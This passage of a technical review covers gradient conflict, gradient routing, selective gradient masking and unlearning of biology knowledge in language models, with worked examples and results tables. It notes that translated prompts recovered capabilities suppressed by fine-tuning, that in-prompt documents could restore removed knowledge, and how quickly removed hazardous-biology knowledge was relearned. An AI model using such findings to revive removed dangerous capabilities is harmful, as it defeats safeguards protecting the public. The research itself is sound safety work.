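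Superposition concerns activations, and its consequences for weights are less direct. Chindemi and Grewe (2026) point out in *The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights* that knowing features share directions isn't enough to tell which weights compute them.

### A loss that depends only on the output

The usual training loss is the same for any two arrangements of the weights that compute the same function. In an attention head, for example, the value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ affect the result only through their product. For any rotation $R$,

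$$W_OW_V=(W_OR^{-1})(RW_V) ,$$

so rotating the channels between the two matrices leaves the head's output unchanged. Suppose one channel has the value $a$ and serves copying, while another has the value $b$ and serves recall. A rotation by 45 degrees turns them into $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(b-a)/\sqrt2$, and both new channels now serve both purposes. The loss is the same before and after, as is the common penalty on the squares of the weights. Neither gives training a reason to prefer the separate version.

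Feed-forward neurons have less of this freedom because the nonlinearity acts on each one individually. This may be one reason Wei and colleagues found less overlap between safety and utility weights in the feed-forward matrices than in attention.

Chindemi and Grewe use the term "weight entanglement" for a network whose functions depend on overlapping sets of parameters, so that nobody can reliably identify or change the parameters of one function alone. They argue that backpropagation does nothing to prevent this, because it makes the weights on every active path eligible for an update without first determining which part of the computation needs correcting. For example, if a network misjudges how fast an object is moving, the correction may also change weights that help it recognise the object.

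They accept weight sharing because it helps a network apply what it learned on one task to another, but they want each reusable component to keep the same identifiable set of parameters wherever the network uses it. A component that judges relevance for both adherence and noise robustness would meet this standard if removing its weights impaired that judgement and left unrelated functions mostly intact.

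Switching on only part of a network for each input is not enough to keep capabilities apart. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few modules, called experts, but one expert can still perform several entangled functions. Chindemi and Grewe propose "weight operators", modules that each learn one reusable transformation. Training updates only the operators an input selects. In their first example, Vector Networks, learned operators could work together in combinations absent from training.

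They also warn against treating every lost capability as overwritten. They cite earlier work on language models in which translating prompts into other languages recovered some capabilities that fine-tuning had suppressed. The models still had these capabilities but no longer showed them on the original prompts.

### When shared weights cause conflict

Two tasks can use the same weights without harming each other. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of their losses with respect to the shared weights $w$. A training step of size $\eta$ on task B changes the loss on task A by approximately

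$$\mathcal{L}_A(w-\eta g_B)-\mathcal{L}_A(w)\approx-\eta\,g_A\cdot g_B .$$

The dot product $g_A\cdot g_B$ multiplies matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. The table shows three cases for two shared weights, with $g_A=(2,1)$ and $\eta=0.1$.

| Gradient of task B | Dot product | Change in task A's loss |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | 3 | −0.3 |
| $(1, -2)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $(-1, -1)$ | −3 | +0.3 |

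Both weights matter to both tasks in every case, but training on B can help A, harm it or have no first-order effect. The gradients $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ have the same absolute values, so a score based on absolute or squared gradients is the same for both. An overlap count based on such scores therefore can't show whether the shared weights cause conflict.

Gradients that agree at first can also conflict later. Suppose two tasks share a single weight $w$, with losses $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ for A and $\tfrac12(w-2)^2$ for B. At $w=0$ the gradients are −1 and −2, so a small step on either task lowers both losses. Training on A until its loss is zero brings $w$ to 1. Training on B afterwards brings $w$ to 2 and raises A's loss to 0.5.

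Training on both tasks together ends at $w=1.5$, where each loss is 0.125 and the gradients are exactly opposite. Opposed gradients are therefore unsurprising near the end of joint training. They show that no single setting of the weights is best for both tasks, but the compromise may raise each task's loss only slightly.

### Sharing across 15 tasks

In *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 15 tasks, including sentiment analysis and summarising, in Llama3-3B and Qwen3-4B. They found that most of the neurons and parameters active for one task were also active for others, and some were active for all 15. They attribute interference between tasks to conflicting gradients in these shared parts.

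Their overlap counts are evidence of sharing but not of conflict. They judged neurons by the absolute value of their average activation and parameters by squared gradients, both of which discard sign. They also counted shared experts in a model with eight experts, selecting four for each task. Fifteen tasks make 60 selections, so each expert was selected for 7.5 tasks on average, regardless of how well the model separated the tasks.

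The training results are better evidence of whether sharing weights hurts performance. Wang and colleagues trained six models with ordinary LoRA. Models trained on all 15 tasks together scored only 0.2 to 1.7 points lower than models trained on each task alone. When they trained on the tasks one after another, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 8.5 to 13.2 points by the end. The tasks shared LoRA weights in both cases, so sharing alone can't explain the much larger loss in sequential training.

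The BADIT method searches for abilities that several tasks can use, instead of giving each task its own weights. It uses singular value decomposition to split a feed-forward matrix in each layer into eight experts and a frozen remainder. During training, it regroups the pieces of these experts to keep the experts' gradients nearly at right angles to each other. This reduced the average loss on earlier tasks to between 6.0 and 10.3 points, but training took about 22% longer than with a comparable mixture of experts.

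Wang and colleagues measured angles of around 90 degrees between the gradients of different experts and around 60 degrees between those of pieces of the same expert. These angles are between gradients for different parts of the network, whereas the dot product in the table is between two tasks' gradients for the same weights. Even if different experts' gradients are at right angles, a training step on one task can raise another task's loss if both tasks use the same expert.

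### Aligned gradients and forgotten skills

*WeAct* (Shi, Yin et al., 2026) trained one LoRA adapter for Qwen3-32B on planning, searching and writing, the three stages of an online research task. At ten points during training, it measured the cosine between each pair of capabilities' gradients, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Most cosines were positive, so a small training step on one capability would usually have helped the others.

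The gradients still differed in size, and the gap grew during training. Writing had the smallest gradients at every one of the ten points except the first. A capability with small gradients has less influence on a joint update, even when its gradients don't conflict with those of other capabilities.

In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues trained the three capabilities one after another, in all six orders. The table shows how much of the accuracy gained on each capability disappeared during later training on the others.

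| Adapters | Planning | Searching | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared adapter, rank 32 | 11.7% | 22.6% | 46.2% |
| One shared adapter, rank 96 | 12.7% | 24.7% | 49.2% |
| Three adapters, assigned at random | 9.9% | 15.6% | 42.4% |
| One adapter per capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages for writing are large partly because writing initially gained only about three points. Shi and colleagues explain the performance losses as in the example with one shared weight. Once a capability fits its data well, its gradient is small, and later training can raise its loss through higher-order effects. This is plausible, but the cosines come from joint training and the performance losses from sequential training. They also ran the sequential experiment with only one random seed.

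Tripling the adapter's rank did not reduce the losses, so a shortage of trainable weights probably didn't cause them. Splitting the weights at random helped only a little, because each adapter still received examples of all three capabilities. The zeros for separate adapters follow from the design, since later training can't change the earlier adapters. This design required choosing which data could change each adapter, but it didn't require locating any capability, because every adapter covered all the attention and feed-forward matrices.

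WeAct keeps the adapters separate and lets the model switch between them while it works. It averaged 45.5% on eight research benchmarks when it used the adapters in a prescribed order, and 43.2% when the model chose between them. Fine-tuning all the weights gave 42.8%, a single adapter of the same total size gave 38.7%, and the best method for merging the three adapters gave 35.7%.

Switching adapters suits a task with successive stages. But to choose the right adapter for adherence or noise robustness, the model would first have to judge whether a document is relevant.

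### Gradient routing

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) separated capabilities during training by controlling which data could update which parts of a network. In its simplest form, their method leaves the forward pass unchanged and multiplies gradients by a mask of ones and zeros in the backward pass. If a training example produces gradients of 0.4 and −0.3 at two neurons and the mask is $(1, 0)$, only the 0.4 continues backwards, so the example can't change the weights that feed the second neuron.

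Cloud and colleagues added neurons to selected layers and trained the model from scratch so that a capability could later be removed. They directed updates from the target text mainly to the new neurons, deleted these neurons after training, and briefly fine-tuned the model on other text to repair the damage.

They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The target was stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands, about a fifth of the data. When only some of these stories had labels, routing removed the target better than data filtering, which means discarding the labelled stories and training a new model. With complete labels, filtering was the most resistant to relearning from 64 target stories. Routing was about as resistant as the unlearning method RMU after an adjustment for general damage. Routing also worsened performance on other stories, more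 so when they routed more text.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the success with incomplete labels to an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled stories creates features in the new neurons that also help the model predict unlabelled stories about forests. This reduces the model's errors on those stories, so training is less likely to build the same features in other weights. The effect did not appear in a comparison model that kept its special module inactive on unlabelled stories.

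Absorption can also extend beyond the chosen text. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed gradients for the word "California" to one entry of the token vectors. After training, this entry was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", whose gradients they had not routed.

In a larger model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. The next table shows how much the loss rose after they deleted these neurons, and how much of the rise remained after further training, first on general text for 32 steps and then on two hazardous biology texts.

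| Test text | After deletion | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | +1.69 | +0.18 |
| Hazardous biology, excluding the 20 words | +1.64 | +0.17 |
| General web text | +1.94 | +0.03 |

Deleting the neurons alone damaged performance on general text more than on biology, so by a simple removal test they were not specific to biology. Biology became the more damaged of the two only after further training, when performance on general text recovered almost completely and performance on biology recovered less. The gap was similar without the 20 routed words, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

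Cloud and colleagues also separated two behaviours in a small grid game, where a player could move to a diamond or a ghost. They gave the network one module for each destination, and when a label revealed which destination the player had reached, they routed the update to that module. At a labelling rate of 5%, the diamond module alone did about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels. Separating these behaviours is closer to separating adherence from noise robustness than removing a topic is, but each module could play the game by itself, whereas a module that only decides whether a document is relevant could not answer a question by itself.

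### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a variant called selective gradient masking (SGTM), which computes all gradients normally and then sets those of selected weights to zero. The earlier method stopped the gradient signal on its way back through the network. This also changed the gradients of other weights, and the weight matrix after the masked neurons could still learn from the target text.

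SGTM reserves a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in each layer for the target topic. How each piece of text trains the model depends on its label:

- Text labelled as the target topic updates only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as other material runs with the reserved weights set to zero, so the remaining weights learn to work without them.
- Unlabelled text trains all the weights normally.

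Setting the reserved weights to zero after training removes the topic. *LACUNA* uses similar gradient masks to plant facts in known weights.

Shilov and colleagues applied SGTM to biology in a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. For comparison, they trained one model without biology articles and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. At any given loss on general topics, SGTM had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model. It needed about 5% to 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

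They then trained each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything.

| Removal method | Steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering biology only | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering biology and related topics | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

By this measure, removing the reserved weights was about as durable as never training on the filtered articles. Some of SGTM's resistance to relearning might come from its worse general performance, so Shilov and colleagues also retrained filtered models that they had stopped early, at the same general loss as SGTM. In the later stages of retraining, SGTM relearned biology at about the same rate as the model filtered for biology only.

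A smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories showed how much unlabelled text leaked into the unreserved weights. When 144 million Spanish tokens, a fifth of the Spanish text, had no label, the model predicted Spanish after the reserved weights were removed about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore about 0.7%. It decreased as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but the training data also grew and the reserved share shrank, so model size may not be the only cause.

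The gradients in this model fit the intended division. Even without masking, Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights, relative to their size, than English text did, so a gradient score could have helped to find them. The unreserved weights, however, had gradients of similar size for both languages. The reserved weights became specialised only because the researchers controlled their updates, so the result does not imply that ordinary training creates a comparable set of Spanish weights.

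These experiments used small models, measured removal by loss, and did not test dangerous skills. Shilov and colleagues also expect that someone could restore the missing knowledge by supplying it in the prompt, for example in a document about the removed topic.

### Does separation make unlearning easier?

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, used SGTM to create models with different degrees of separation. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia, applying SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. They kept the reserved weights and tried to remove biology knowledge with three standard methods, none of which used the location of those weights.

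More SGTM training moved the average internal vectors for biology further from those for other topics, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. Wybitul and colleagues compared the models by measuring the damage to other topics when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With RMU and WGA, the damage in the most separated models was about a quarter of that in the ordinary model. With a third method, which moves the weights away from their original values, it was about three quarters, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

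Since the data and unlearning methods stayed the same, these results are fairly direct evidence that a model's internal organisation affects how selectively it can forget. It is less clear that entanglement was the cause, because SGTM also concentrates biology in a few weights and, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge, may have changed other properties of the models. The models' ranking also didn't fully match their degree of separation, since the model with 20% SGTM training did about as well under RMU as the most separated models.

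Closely related topics were harder to protect. Biology moved only about two-thirds as far from medicine, chemistry and environmental science as it did from other topics, and unlearning damaged these subjects more. Adherence and noise robustness may be harder still to separate, because both require judging whether the same documents are relevant. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one capability may necessarily harm another that depends on it. Gradient masks could send the two behaviours' updates to different weights, but the model would then have to learn to judge relevance separately in each set of weights or keep that judgement in weights that both behaviours use.
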